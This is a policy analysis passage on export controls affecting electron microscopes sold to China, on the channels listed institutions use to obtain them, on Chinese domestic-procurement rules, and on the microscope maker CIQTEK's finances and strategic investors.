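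In September 2024 the United States put a worldwide licence requirement on several kinds of advanced equipment through the rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024). Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) says the rule follows controls that allied countries had adopted and adds a licence exception for partner countries. The new categories listed in Thomson Reuters' *US implements new export controls on quantum computing and other advanced technologies* (2024) include 3B903, which covers scanning electron microscopes (SEMs) designed to image chips.

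An SEM falls into this category only if it meets every condition in the entry. *Classification Details*, a copy of the entry, lists conditions that include a stage that positions the sample to better than 30 nm, checked by laser interferometry, and images of more than 200 million pixels whose edges overlap by less than 5 percent. A square image of that size is about 14,000 pixels on a side and, at 3 nm per pixel, would cover an area roughly 42 micrometres across. An instrument that accurately places such images side by side can map a whole layer of a circuit.

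These conditions describe a machine for copying a chip's layout, and none of them concerns resolution. A laboratory SEM sharp enough to show a broken wire on a 5 nm chip could easily fall outside the category because its stage is less precise. The control therefore probably affects reverse engineering more than ordinary failure analysis.

Japan's control looks similar. Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items* reports that in the same month Japan added SEMs for imaging semiconductor devices to its controlled items, along with related software that can generate multilayered GDS II data. GDS II is a standard file format for chip layouts, so the software turns pictures of a chip back into a design. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes later amendments, none of which removes the control. Hamamoto notes that Japan's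 list controls require a licence for every destination but do not ban sales to China.

Japan's rules are especially important because JEOL and Hitachi are the obvious alternatives to Thermo Fisher. In January 2025 the Japanese government proposed tighter limits on equipment for testing and measuring chips (CSIS, *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2025). It also revised its "catch-all" controls on goods that no list covers, creating a separate category for those with a high risk of military use (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). According to Hamamoto, this category includes inspection equipment, and exporters must now check who will use it and for what. Whether a product belongs in the category depends on its customs code, and Hamamoto does not mention microscopes.

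Japan also keeps an End User List, which grew to 835 organizations in 15 countries and regions in October 2025. A separate measure covers know-how, including how to design and manufacture SEMs and TEMs (Baker McKenzie, 2024). It hinders Chinese microscope makers more than users.

### Instruments bought before the listing

Organizations keep the instruments they already own when they are listed. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC in late 2020, so both had years to buy American instruments without an Entity List licence. By the estimates above, nearly half of the TEMs that China imported in the decade to 2025 arrived before 2021. No public record shows how many went to SMIC or Huawei, but a foundry cannot develop advanced processes without electron microscopes, so SMIC certainly had some.

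Universities bought foreign equipment openly in those years. In October 2019 the tender site 中国招标投标网 carried a repeat invitation to bid from Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States added to the Entity List in 2020. The university wanted a system that separates proteins and nanoparticles in a flow of liquid, and it advertised in English and Chinese and invited bids from abroad. The notice is evidence of intent, not of a purchase. The system is not a microscope, but a large engineering university is very unlikely to have lacked electron microscopes in the same period.

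Institutions that were listed earlier have fewer useful instruments from before their listing. The United States added the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), China's nuclear weapons laboratory, to the Entity List in 1997. Any American microscope it bought before then is now about 30 years old and of little use on a modern chip.

Instruments acquired before a listing also become harder to maintain. The manufacturer may stop sending engineers, and the Coastal case suggests that even minor American spare parts need a licence. An SEM with a worn-out electron source is useless until someone replaces it. The value of these older instruments to SMIC and Huawei therefore depends partly on whether the companies can get parts and service elsewhere, and it should shrink over time.

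### Suppliers outside US jurisdiction

A Czech or Japanese company that uses few American parts can often sell to a listed institute without a US export licence. The one microscope delivery mentioned at the start of this section seems to be such a sale. The Chinese company that sells instruments made by Delong, a Czech company, reported the delivery with photographs on 教育装备采购网, a procurement site for education equipment. It said it had installed a 25-kilovolt Delong TEM at the Military Veterinary Research Institute in 2024 and trained the operators.

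A seller's report of an installation is much better evidence than a tender, although the seller has an interest in advertising its customers. The report does not mention the Entity List. The institute's parent, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, has been on the list since December 2021, along with eleven research institutes, so this institute is probably listed too. The instrument would not help with a lamella from a 5 nm chip.

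Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing that has long been on the list, has shown a willingness to buy abroad. In October 2024 it invited bids for two systems that record electrical activity in the brain, with a budget of 1.25 million yuan and 90 days for delivery and installation. The tender allowed bidders to offer imported goods. The notice does not name a winner, so the university may have bought Chinese systems, but its administrators evidently thought a foreign supplier might bid.

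The evidence that suppliers in allied countries sell to restricted Chinese buyers is better for chip production equipment. In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, had sold parts to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that supplies the Chinese army. Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025) quotes ASML as saying that it could not confirm the report, but that everything it sells either has a licence or does not need one. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* adds that the responsible Dutch ministry does not regard every component as strategic. If both statements are right, the sale was legal, and a European microscope maker could legally make a similar one.

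American restrictions may even have increased such sales. A US House committee investigated the five leading makers of chip production tools and found, according to an AFP article on SpaceWar, that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron had substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies while Washington tightened its controls on American firms. China accounted for 39 percent of the five companies' combined revenue. The microscope makers JEOL, Hitachi, Zeiss and Tescan have the same commercial incentive, but the committee's findings do not cover them.

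But allied countries have their own restrictions. Japan has put CAEP on its End User List, according to the Daily Mirror's *Japan adds Chinese nuclear weapons lab and others to WMD concern list*. Japanese exporters now need government approval to sell to CAEP unless the goods clearly will not help make weapons of mass destruction.

### Resellers and front companies

CAEP is also the best-documented case of buying through intermediaries. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* reports that The Wall Street Journal reviewed CAEP's procurement documents and found that it had obtained chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia from resellers in China at least a dozen times since 2020. The newspaper also found at least 34 CAEP research papers from the previous decade that mentioned using American chips. These papers strengthen the case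 considerably, because procurement documents alone don't prove that the chips were delivered.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei spent a year on a similar investigation of machine tools. It analysed more than 900 bidding and contract documents that CAEP had published since 2022 and concluded that the laboratory had bought many Western machine tools this way, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*. Machine tools are more like microscopes than chips are, because they are large and expensive, need installation, and can often be traced individually by their makers. If intermediaries could deliver them to a nuclear weapons laboratory, they could probably deliver a dual-beam microscope.

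American prosecutors have described how sales to listed institutions work. In 2025, an American company agreed to plead guilty over the sale of chip-design hardware, software and related technology to a listed Chinese university. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 Million Penalty for Illegal Exports* says the sales went through a front company for more than six years, and some employees of the company's Chinese subsidiary kept information about them from others. A Justice Department indictment alleges that two people used intermediary companies between 2015 and 2018 to get a machine for cutting wafers into chips for Chengdu GaStone Technology Company, which the Commerce Department had listed in 2014.

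No published US enforcement case appears to involve an electron microscope or a focused ion beam. The nearest ones concern other laboratory equipment and goods for chip designers:

- A US company admitted selling neural recording systems, which pick up signals from electrodes in animals' brains, to listed Chinese parties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* notes that BIS had proposed specific controls on brain-computer interfaces but not finalized them, so the buyers' listing was what made a licence necessary.
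- SP Industries, a Pennsylvania company that also trades as SP Scientific, agreed to pay $80,000 over four shipments to Huawei and two of its subsidiaries, including its chip designer HiSilicon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) said the shipments took place after Huawei's listing in May 2019.

The lack of an enforcement case involving microscopes is weak evidence that sales to listed institutions do not happen. Investigators may have concentrated on chips and production tools, and selling a foreign-made microscope to a listed buyer may not break any US law.

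CAEP's papers suggest that a systematic search of papers by listed institutes would be a better way to identify the instruments they use. Researchers in materials science and electronics routinely name the microscope they used, and sometimes the model. The search would miss secret work, and some researchers may have used a microscope that belongs to another institution.

### Unlisted universities and service laboratories

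A listed institute can do without its own instrument if someone else will examine its samples. Westlake University, for example, accepts outside samples for its plasma dual-beam. Commercial failure-analysis laboratories sell similar services.

US rules apply mainly to the export or transfer of an instrument. When a listed institute sends samples to another laboratory, the instrument stays with its lawful owner, which makes the practice hard to control. It also leaves little trace, because laboratories have no reason to publish their customers' names. There is no public evidence that a listed institute has sent samples to Westlake University, and it is unclear from the university's page whether it turns any customers away.

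The channel is also less useful for secret or lengthy work. A state laboratory studying how to defeat the protections on an AI chip might not want to give samples to a university's staff, and the work could take months of trial and error on the same machine. But an outside service would be enough for preparing a few lamellae.

### Second-hand instruments

Listed institutions could plausibly buy second-hand instruments, but such purchases are undocumented. Chinese universities and companies have bought thousands of electron microscopes, and some must be resold when a laboratory closes or upgrades. A private sale within China would not appear in customs data or public tenders.

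The sale of a used instrument would still fall under US rules if the instrument itself does. The Exyte case concerned transfers within China, and Arnold & Porter point out that refurbished equipment can keep its American status. The buyer's main difficulty would probably be technical. A used TEM needs careful dismantling, a suitable room and realignment, and a manufacturer that did not know about the sale might refuse to help.

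### Chinese-made replacements and electron-beam lithography

A listed institute can buy a Chinese-made microscope without a foreign licence, although the maker may need licences for imported parts. Chinese companies sell SEMs and have begun to sell TEMs, so this channel is the most likely to grow.

One case suggests that foreign controls have sometimes left Chinese researchers with no supplier. Electron-beam lithography machines write patterns on a wafer with a focused electron beam, using much the same electron optics as SEM. Global Times' *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) reports on Xizhi, a 100-kilovolt machine from a quantum research institute of Zhejiang University. A project representative said that export controls had for years kept Zhejiang Lab and the University of Science and Technology of China from buying such machines.

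The representative was promoting the Chinese replacement and had reason to exaggerate the shortage, but the claim is believable. Electron-beam lithography machines make chips, and governments control production tools more strictly than laboratory instruments. Few companies make the machines, so a refusal by two or three governments could cut off the supply. SEMs, TEMs and dual-beams come from more companies, and the specific controls on SEMs cover only some models. The case is good evidence that controls can work when every supplier's government enforces them, but it is weak evidence on whether the same two institutions could buy a microscope.

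The article also does not establish that they now have a replacement. It describes Xizhi as both in testing and on the market, and it names no customer.

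## China's policies for replacing imported scientific instruments

In 2018 Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper affiliated with China's science ministry, ran a series on 35 technologies that China imported because it could not make them well enough or in large enough numbers. These included TEMs, according to the South China Morning Post, and another article covered SEMs. The Chinese term for such technologies, *kabozi*, means roughly "gripping the neck" and is translated as "choke points" or "strangleholds".

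The Education Ministry later summarized the series, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated the summary as *35 key stranglehold technologies*. CSET notes in a separate brief that the articles were specific and discussed what would happen if named foreign suppliers cut China off. The worst dependencies were on products dominated by one company or a handful of companies. TEMs are such a product, with only three major foreign suppliers.

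Concern about imported instruments dates back to at least 2000. *Domestic instrument industry in china* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a paper from that year that called for faster development of Chinese instruments, and one from 2007 whose title describes a higher domestic share as the foundation of independent innovation. The government already had some ways to act on this concern, and in 2026 it added a fixed price advantage for Chinese-made goods in public tenders.

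### Grants to develop instruments

The National Key R&D Program, one of the central government's main research funds since 2016, has a funding line for major scientific instruments. Officials publish calls for proposals that specify an instrument and set performance targets, and teams of companies, universities and institutes apply. Chinese electron microscope makers are among the recipients.

Grants pay for engineers and prototypes, which helps with a product that may sell only a few dozen units a year, but they do not bring in customers. A university buying a microscope faces the same prices and rules whether or not public money paid to develop the Chinese model. According to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, one problem that the 2018 series identified is that breakthroughs at Chinese universities and institutes often do not become products. The remaining policies therefore aim to influence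 buyers.

### Permission to import

Under article 10 of the Government Procurement Law, public bodies must buy Chinese goods unless an exception applies, such as when the goods are not available in China. The implementing rules allow imports only where there is a real need and after a review (quoted in Wang Bo, Mizuho Bank, 2026). A university that wants to import a microscope asks outside experts to confirm that no Chinese product meets its needs, and sends their opinion to the finance authorities. Central universities and institutes needed approval to import research instruments until 2016, but since then they have only had to file the paperwork.

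The review was a formality for TEMs as long as no Chinese company made one. It became a little harder in 2024, when Bioland Laboratory in Guangzhou launched the TH-F120, a 120-kilovolt model. A university that wants to import a 120-kilovolt TEM now has to explain why the Chinese one is not good enough. Importing a 200- or 300-kilovolt TEM, which chip work usually requires, is easier to justify. The review therefore probably affects basic instruments before the ones that matter most for advanced chips.

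The law also left "Chinese goods" without a clear definition for many years, according to a 2026 report by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency. A Japanese or American company with a factory in China could not be sure whether its products counted as Chinese.

Tax policy softens the effect of the import review. Under the Finance Ministry's tax notice 7 of 2026, research institutes, universities and certain other bodies pay no import duty or value-added tax on instruments that China cannot make, or whose Chinese versions do not perform well enough. The exemption runs for the five-year plan period that began in 2026. Value-added tax on most goods is 13 percent, so the exemption saves about 1.3 million yuan in that tax on a TEM with a pre-tax price of 10 million yuan. The import review applies a very similar condition, so if officials decide that a Chinese model is adequate, a university may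 lose both its permission to import and its tax exemption.

### Loans and subsidies for new equipment

In September 2022 the People's Bank of China offered banks 200 billion yuan of cheap funding to lend for equipment renewal in education, health and several other sectors. Banks could charge at most 3.2 percent interest, and the central government paid 2.5 percentage points of that for two years, leaving borrowers to pay about 0.7 percent. On a loan of 3.45 million yuan, the budget for Nanjing Forestry University's scanning electron microscope, the subsidy would cut annual interest from about 110,000 yuan to 24,000, saving about 5 percent of the price over two years.

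The subsidy applied to loans in the last quarter of 2022. This short window probably mattered more than the interest rate, because it gave universities a reason to buy immediately what they might otherwise have bought over several years. The terms do not appear to have favoured Chinese goods, and a buyer with only weeks to choose a microscope is likely to pick a model its staff already know, which in 2022 usually meant a foreign one. The loans may therefore have added to the stock of imported instruments.

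In March 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, followed with a broader plan to replace old equipment across the economy, including teaching and research equipment at universities. The government has paid for part of the plan with special treasury bonds. Here too, the money raises demand for instruments in general, and the procurement rules determine how much of it reaches Chinese makers.

### The domestic-product standard

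The State Council's General Office filled the gap in the definition with notice 34 of 2025, which is dated 28 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the European Chamber's *Statement on the Notice on Implementing Domestic Product Standards* (2025), the Finance Ministry's December 2024 draft already contained a component requirement and a 20 percent price preference.

The final notice sets up to three conditions for a domestic product:

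- The factory must be in China and must turn materials or components into a new product with a new name and use. Assembly is enough. Packaging, labelling, simple painting and polishing are not.
- Components made in China must account for a minimum share of the product's cost.
- For certain products, specified key components must also come from China, and specified production steps must take place there.

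Until a rule for electron microscopes takes full effect, any microscope assembled in China counts as domestic, even if every important part comes from abroad. The Finance Ministry has five years from January 2026 to set the required cost shares and key components for each product, and each requirement will come with a transition period of three to five years. The rule for electron microscopes could therefore take full effect as late as the end of 2035.

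For the cost test, accountants will also normally trace the origin of parts only two levels down. In an SEM, the electron column would probably be a first-level component and the electron gun inside it a second-level one. The full cost of a second-level component counts as Chinese if it is made in China, and none of it counts otherwise. A gun built in China around an imported emitter would therefore count as entirely Chinese. The requirement on key components could close this loophole, but only if the ministry lists the emitter itself.

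### How the price preference works

When domestic and non-domestic products compete in a tender, the buyer deducts 20 percent from the domestic bid before comparing prices, but still pays the full amount if that bid wins. A Chinese-made SEM offered at 3.45 million yuan competes as if it cost 2.76 million, so its maker can charge 25 percent more than a foreign competitor and still tie on price.

Under the Finance Ministry's tendering rules, a buyer that scores quality as well as price must give price at least 30 of the 100 points for goods. The cheapest bid gets all the price points, and the others get points in proportion. If a Chinese-made SEM and an imported one both cost 3.45 million yuan, the preference for Chinese goods gives the Chinese one 30 points and the imported one 24. The imported SEM still wins if the evaluators rate it more than 6 points better on everything else. The preference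 can therefore decide between similar instruments, but it matters little when one is clearly better, unless the buyer gives price much more weight.

Shanghai's implementing rules of April 2026 let bidders combine the preference with an existing one for small firms. If the small-firm discount is 10 percent, the Chinese SEM is scored as if it cost 70 percent of its actual price, and an imported one at the same price gets 21 of the 30 points for price. Many Chinese instrument makers started small, so the combination may help them more than the new preference alone.

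The discount also applies to an entire package that includes imported items, provided domestic products make up at least 80 percent of its cost. Shanghai's formula counts services toward the total cost but not toward the domestic share. Suppose a supplier offers a domestic SEM that cost 2.4 million yuan to make, an imported X-ray detector that cost 400,000, and installation and training that cost 200,000. The SEM makes up exactly 80 percent of the cost, so the whole bid gets the discount. If training costs another 100,000 yuan, the share drops to 77 percent and the supplier loses the discount. Suppliers therefore have a strong incentive to keep imported accessories cheap or leave them out.

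### Foreign companies' Chinese factories

The notice gives state-owned, private and foreign-owned companies the same treatment, and it forbids buyers from specifying a brand or restricting where a brand is registered or who owns it. A December 2025 joint opinion by the finance and industry ministries adds that goods made in bonded zones count as made in China. Factories in these zones can use imported parts before customs duties apply, so the zones suit companies that want to assemble foreign components.

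Foreign brands have already used the rule. In June 2026 a supplier declared in Henan that several Nikon optical microscopes from a factory in Nanjing were domestic products. A declaration in Shanghai did the same for pipettes and plastic labware from Thermo Fisher's Chinese company. These products would get the same 20 percent advantage as a Chinese brand.

Neither case involves an electron microscope, and the Thermo Fisher models in the university registers described earlier come from Czechia. But the rule gives Thermo Fisher, JEOL and others a reason to assemble some models in China. Until a component requirement takes effect, they could do so with imported columns and detectors. This would raise the domestic share in official statistics without reducing China's dependence on foreign parts and knowledge.

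### What suppliers certify

A supplier claims the preference by signing a declaration that names the factory and, where a requirement exists, states the domestic share of component costs. Buyers are not allowed to ask for further proof. Suppliers must produce accounts and purchase contracts only if someone disputes the claim or the authorities inspect it. A false declaration carries legal penalties.

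Since no cost share is in force yet, suppliers may leave that field blank, but some fill it in. The Nikon declaration gives 75 percent for one model and keeps the template's placeholder text for others. A chip supplier's declaration from April 2026 gives 90 percent for wafers that SMIC makes on its old 110 nm process. 上海杰晟科学仪器有限公司 (2026), a Shanghai instrument dealer, gives 100 percent for ultrasonic cleaners and other laboratory equipment.

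The most detailed examples come from a Shanghai company that supplies equipment for teaching chipmaking. In a declaration dated 28 July 2026, it certifies at least 80 percent domestic content for every item, including a lithography machine and a probe station, which holds a chip under needles for electrical tests but works on much larger features than a nanoprober. The items also include a Lenovo ThinkPad computer. ThinkPads normally have Intel or AMD processors, which are among their most expensive parts, so the figure is plausible only if the supplier counted the whole motherboard as Chinese. The rules allow accounting at that level in some cases. The factory address for 19 kinds of equipment, including vacuum pumps, is a unit on the 26th floor of a building in Zhengzhou, an unusual place to manufacture them.

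Three days later, the same company certified at least 80 percent for disposable cups, toothpicks and purified water in its next declaration. It probably took the number from the rule on mixed packages, where 80 percent is the threshold, rather than calculating each product's component costs. Competitors have little reason to challenge the figure, because leaving the field blank would currently earn the same discount. These declarations show that suppliers are using the new system, but they provide almost no evidence of where an instrument's parts come from.

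### Effect on electron microscope purchases

It is too early to measure what the price preference has done. It began in January 2026, so the tender count for 2025 belongs to the period before it, and a full year under the new rule will not be complete until the end of 2026. Even the earlier period lacks a good series of domestic shares:

| | Before the recent policies | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
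| SEMs, by number | About 5 to 10 percent Chinese-made, according to the 2018 series | No published share; Guanyan counts 26 brands in 2025 tenders |
| SEMs, by value | No figure | No published share; imports dominate the high end |
| TEMs | None before the 2024 launch | A few Chinese models on sale, no published share |

Chinese brands' market share may also look different when measured by number of purchases rather than by value. If they won 30 percent of SEM tenders at half the average price of foreign brands, their share by value would be only about 18 percent. A company or ministry that wants to show progress will naturally quote the number of instruments, but value is the better guide to who supplies the advanced ones.

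The older policies do not seem to have reduced China's total purchases abroad. Imports under the customs heading for electron microscopes seem to have more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, though wafer-inspection tools probably account for part of the increase. Grants, import reviews and renewal loans were all in effect for at least part of that period. Imports might have risen even faster without them, but there is no sign yet of Chinese instruments replacing foreign ones on a large scale.

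The procurement rules also apply only to public bodies. Universities and research institutes made up about 72 percent of the value of SEM tenders in 2025, so the preference will cover most of that market. It does not apply to Huawei or SMIC, which do not buy under the Government Procurement Law. A chip plant will choose a Chinese microscope if the instrument works well enough, if export controls leave no alternative or if officials press the plant to do so, but the 20 percent discount will not affect its choice.

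Notice 34 should at least make the effect easier to track, because buyers must now publish the winner's declaration with the tender result. Anyone who collects the SEM and TEM awards could count how many went to products certified as domestic, though they would have to separate Chinese brands from foreign brands that assemble in China.

### Why laboratories still prefer imports

The 2018 series put much of the blame on Chinese buyers. According to CSET's summary, Chinese companies buying important high-end components prefer foreign suppliers they trust to untested or inferior domestic ones. The same reasoning applies to microscopes, since a modest saving on the instrument is not worth the risk of losing an irreplaceable sample.

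Buyers' preference for established instruments sustains itself because new makers need customers to find the faults in their instruments, but customers want instruments whose faults others have already found. Discounts lower prices and grants support design, but neither gives buyers ten years of evidence that a microscope will keep working. Public tenders could help build that record if they put enough Chinese instruments into university laboratories, where breakdowns are less disruptive than in chip plants.

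Cui and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Han Fengqin and Chen Yaping of why China depends on imported instruments, as well as work on the quality of Chinese instruments and the difficulties of developing large ones. A 2023 paper by Li Tianzhu and colleagues treats mergers and acquisitions as a way for instrument companies to advance. Western firms have grown this way, as Thermo Fisher did when it bought FEI, but Chinese firms would find it harder because Western and Japanese governments now examine Chinese takeovers of technology companies closely.

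Researchers who feel pushed into buying a Chinese instrument have little formal recourse. The complaint procedures in notice 34 and the ministries' opinion are for suppliers who think a competitor has cheated or a buyer has discriminated against them, not for scientists whose new microscope cannot resolve the sample. The evidence of dissatisfaction is therefore mostly indirect. The clearest official sign is the tax exemption, which the government renewed for 2026 to 2030 and which explicitly covers cases where Chinese instruments perform too poorly. Laboratories can also protect themselves before a purchase by specifying a resolution or stability that only an imported model offers, though this becomes harder to justify as Chinese microscopes improve.

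## The Chinese companies that make electron microscopes

CIQTEK, based in Hefei, appears to be the only Chinese firm that sells SEMs, dual-beams and TEMs. Several smaller makers offer a few models each. Most known buyers of these companies' microscopes are universities and research institutes. Other firms, such as Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing, build electron-beam tools that check wafers on the production line, and sell them to chip plants.

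| Maker | Origin | Electron-beam products | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIQTEK | University laboratory in Hefei | SEMs, dual-beams, TEMs | Mostly universities and institutes, some manufacturers |
| Bioland Laboratory | State research laboratory in Guangzhou | 120-kilovolt TEMs | Probably research institutes |
| Suzhou Bozhon | Company in Suzhou | 200-kilovolt TEM | Not public |
| Yidon Technologies | Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Suzhou | SEMs, argon dual-beams | Not public |
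| KYKY | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing | Mainly basic SEMs | Probably universities and industrial laboratories |
| Dongfang Jingyuan | Company in Beijing | Wafer inspection and measurement tools | Chip plants |

### CIQTEK's business

CIQTEK, or Guoyi Quantum in Chinese, started in December 2016 as an offshoot of a magnetic-resonance laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, according to 經濟通's *《Ａ場新股》國儀量子科創板IPO過會，擬籌11.69億元*. Besides microscopes, the company has lines in quantum and spin-resonance instruments, equipment for taking measurements while drilling wells, and gas adsorption, which laboratories use to study porous materials, according to Zhitong Finance's *Guogi Company (688828.SH), which focuses on high-end scientific instrument research and development* (2026).

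In a profile for an October 2026 conference at Peking University, CIQTEK (2026) describes five microscope lines: basic SEMs with tungsten filaments, field-emission SEMs, high-speed SEMs, FIB systems and TEMs. It claims to have delivered "hundreds of complete systems" worldwide, a modest total given that Guanyan estimates Chinese demand for SEMs alone at about 550 a year. The company mentions fields from materials science to forestry but not chips, though it was probably writing for academics.

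The company has grown quickly and has almost stopped losing money. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from 經濟通 and from Zhitong Finance's *A-share subscription* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from main business | 390 | 484 | 663 |
| Net loss | 146 | 86 | 6 |
| Net loss without one-off items | 169 | 104 | 19 |
| Research and development | 131 | 116 | 111 |

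CIQTEK's research spending fell by 15 percent while its revenue rose by 70 percent, so research went from 34 percent of revenue to 17 percent. Meanwhile, selling costs rose from 75 million yuan to 120 million, more than the company spends on research. This is normal for a firm moving from prototypes to products, but a little worrying for one that still has to catch up with Thermo Fisher and JEOL. CIQTEK may have noticed the problem, since it hired more researchers for new instrument projects in the first quarter of 2026, though it also expanded its sales staff. It expects to break even in 2026 at the earliest.

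These figures don't separate microscopes from CIQTEK's other products, so its share of the microscope market has to be guessed. Its total 2025 revenue equals 37 percent of the 1.8 billion yuan in winning SEM bids that Guanyan counts for that year. The company's share must be well below that, because the revenue includes drilling equipment, spectrometers and foreign sales. If half of the revenue came from microscopes, the share would be under 20 percent. CIQTEK would still be a significant supplier, which fits Guanyan's ranking of it as the strongest domestic brand.

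### CIQTEK's customers

CIQTEK has delivered products to more than 80 leading Chinese universities and more than 150 research institutes, according to Zhitong Finance's summary of its prospectus. Its foreign customers include Cornell, Oxford and the National University of Singapore. The summary lists BOE, the battery maker CATL, the carmakers BYD and Chery, the solar manufacturer Longi, an aircraft maker and several state energy groups as corporate customers, but no chip manufacturer.

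The summary includes the nuclear weapons laboratory CAEP and Harbin Institute of Technology, so at least two CIQTEK customers are on the Entity List. The customer list covers everything CIQTEK sells, so they may have bought something other than microscopes, such as a spectrometer. But CIQTEK has no obvious reason to refuse CAEP an SEM or a dual-beam.

### The Shanghai listing

CIQTEK listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, in August 2026. It sold 40.01 million new shares, a tenth of its total after the offering, at 21.22 yuan each. According to its prospectus notice, the sale raised 849 million yuan, or 723 million after costs. The latter is about 60 percent of the 1.169 billion yuan the company had planned to raise for a factory project, a quantum technology institute and a network of application centres. Only part of the money will go to microscopes.

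The shortfall was not due to weak demand. Individual investors applied for about 5,600 times the number of shares initially set aside for them, according to the results announcement that CIQTEK and its sponsor, Huatai United Securities, published on 6 August. At the issue price, CIQTEK was worth about 8.5 billion yuan, nearly 13 times its 2025 revenue, although it had not made an annual profit in any of the three years it reported.

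A fifth of the shares went to selected investors, who did not have to enter the lottery. Four of these were subsidiaries of large companies or, in one case, the company itself:

| Company | Business | Maximum commitment | Shares received | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaDevice | Chip design | 15 million yuan | 8.4 million yuan | 12 months |
| BOE | Displays | 10 million yuan | 5.6 million yuan | 12 months |
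| Giga Force | Chip testing | 5 million yuan | 2.8 million yuan | 12 months |
| Anhui Energy Group | Power and gas | 50 million yuan | 28.1 million yuan | 36 months |

Each signed a framework agreement with CIQTEK. Huatai United Securities (2026) quotes the terms in a report that checks whether the investors were eligible for reserved shares. Under the exchange's rules, an outside company of this kind qualifies if it has a strategic relationship with the issuer or a long-term vision of cooperation, and a signed agreement is the natural way to show this. GigaDevice has recently bought into five other listings as a strategic investor, and BOE's investment subsidiary into four.

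The agreements are still the best public evidence of what Chinese chip companies might do with a Chinese microscope. Huatai also says that CIQTEK gave priority to customers and business partners who could help it test its products and get onto approved supplier lists.

### What GigaDevice, BOE and Giga Force agreed to

**GigaDevice** designs flash memory and microcontrollers, which other companies manufacture. It uses FIBs to edit circuits on prototypes, SEMs to measure cross-sections, and dual-beams to find defects and work out why chips fail. Under the agreement, GigaDevice will put CIQTEK's instruments on a priority list for evaluation when it, or the companies that package and test its chips, choose equipment. It will also encourage chip plants, packaging firms and test laboratories to evaluate and buy CIQTEK's instruments. It will supply chips to store the instruments' firmware and settings,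 and may make improvements to suit their needs in motion control, beam scanning and stage drives.

The agreement does not commit GigaDevice to buying anything. It sets no quantity, price or date, and GigaDevice could give CIQTEK's machines a priority evaluation and still buy from Thermo Fisher. GigaDevice's products mostly use much older processes than 7 nm, so even an order for a circuit-edit machine would not show that the machine can work on an advanced AI chip. The introductions to chip plants may help CIQTEK more than GigaDevice's own orders, because the plants want to please GigaDevice as a customer.

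BOE is already a CIQTEK customer, and the two companies intend to work together on electron guns, detectors and sample stages. BOE also intends to help CIQTEK test customized SEMs, including models that work on the production line, in BOE's display factories and bring them into use there. This help depends on CIQTEK's products being competitive in technology, cost, quality and maintenance. BOE expects CIQTEK to set up a display research unit, with a product manager and technical experts assigned to it, to help with future products.

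CIQTEK has more to do under this agreement than BOE, which can withdraw whenever it judges that an instrument is not good enough. BOE's transistors are far larger than those on a 7 nm chip, so success in a display factory would mainly show that the microscopes are reliable and fast.

**Giga Force** is a commercial laboratory in Shanghai that analyses chips for other companies. It tells investors that its customers include SMIC and Huawei. According to its agreement with CIQTEK, Giga Force imports most of its instruments for chip work. The two companies will explore developing key instruments and parts together and take part in each other's research. Giga Force can also use its channels for spare parts to help CIQTEK improve its microscopes.

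The wording is the loosest of the three. Much of it covers what the companies "can" do, and it contains no purchase target or timetable for replacing imports. But Giga Force is the partner whose work is closest to failure analysis of advanced chips. If it buys a CIQTEK dual-beam and likes it, it could use the instrument to examine chips for SMIC or Huawei, even if neither company owns one.

Anhui Energy's agreement with CIQTEK is more specific than any of these. The group and its subsidiaries plan to start buying CIQTEK's quantum sensing equipment in 2027 to detect gas leaks and monitor power plants. They will prefer CIQTEK's products when the commercial terms are equal, though the amounts depend on later contracts. None of the three electronics companies named a year for buying microscopes.

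Their investments are also too small to show much confidence. Together they put in 16.8 million yuan, only slightly more than Henan Polytechnic University agreed to pay for a single TEM. A better test will be whether CIQTEK's annual reports start to show sales to chip companies.

### The TEM makers

Bioland Laboratory spent about three years developing the TH-F120, the 120-kilovolt TEM it launched in January 2024. People's Daily Online credits the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a partner. Bioland is a research institute, and CIQTEK manufactures and sells the microscope, according to UA.News' *CIQTEK unveils 200-kilovolt TEM-F200 microscope in China* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post article. Dividing the work this way is a sensible response to the 2018 series' complaint that Chinese research breakthroughs often do not become products.

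In October 2026 CIQTEK launched its own 200-kilovolt TEM, the TEM-F200, at a national microscopy conference in Nanjing. Its chairman, He Yu, said the company could now produce and deliver it in volume, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc thương mại hóa kính hiển vi điện tử 0,1 nanomet* (2026). Chip laboratories generally need at least 200 kilovolts, so this is the first CIQTEK TEM that could plausibly interest them.

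In January 2024 Science and Technology Daily reported that China could mass-produce the TH-F120, according to the South China Morning Post. In October 2026 the same newspaper described the TEM-F200 as the step that takes advanced Chinese microscopes from research to commercial products. This suggests that the TH-F120 had not sold in large numbers by then.

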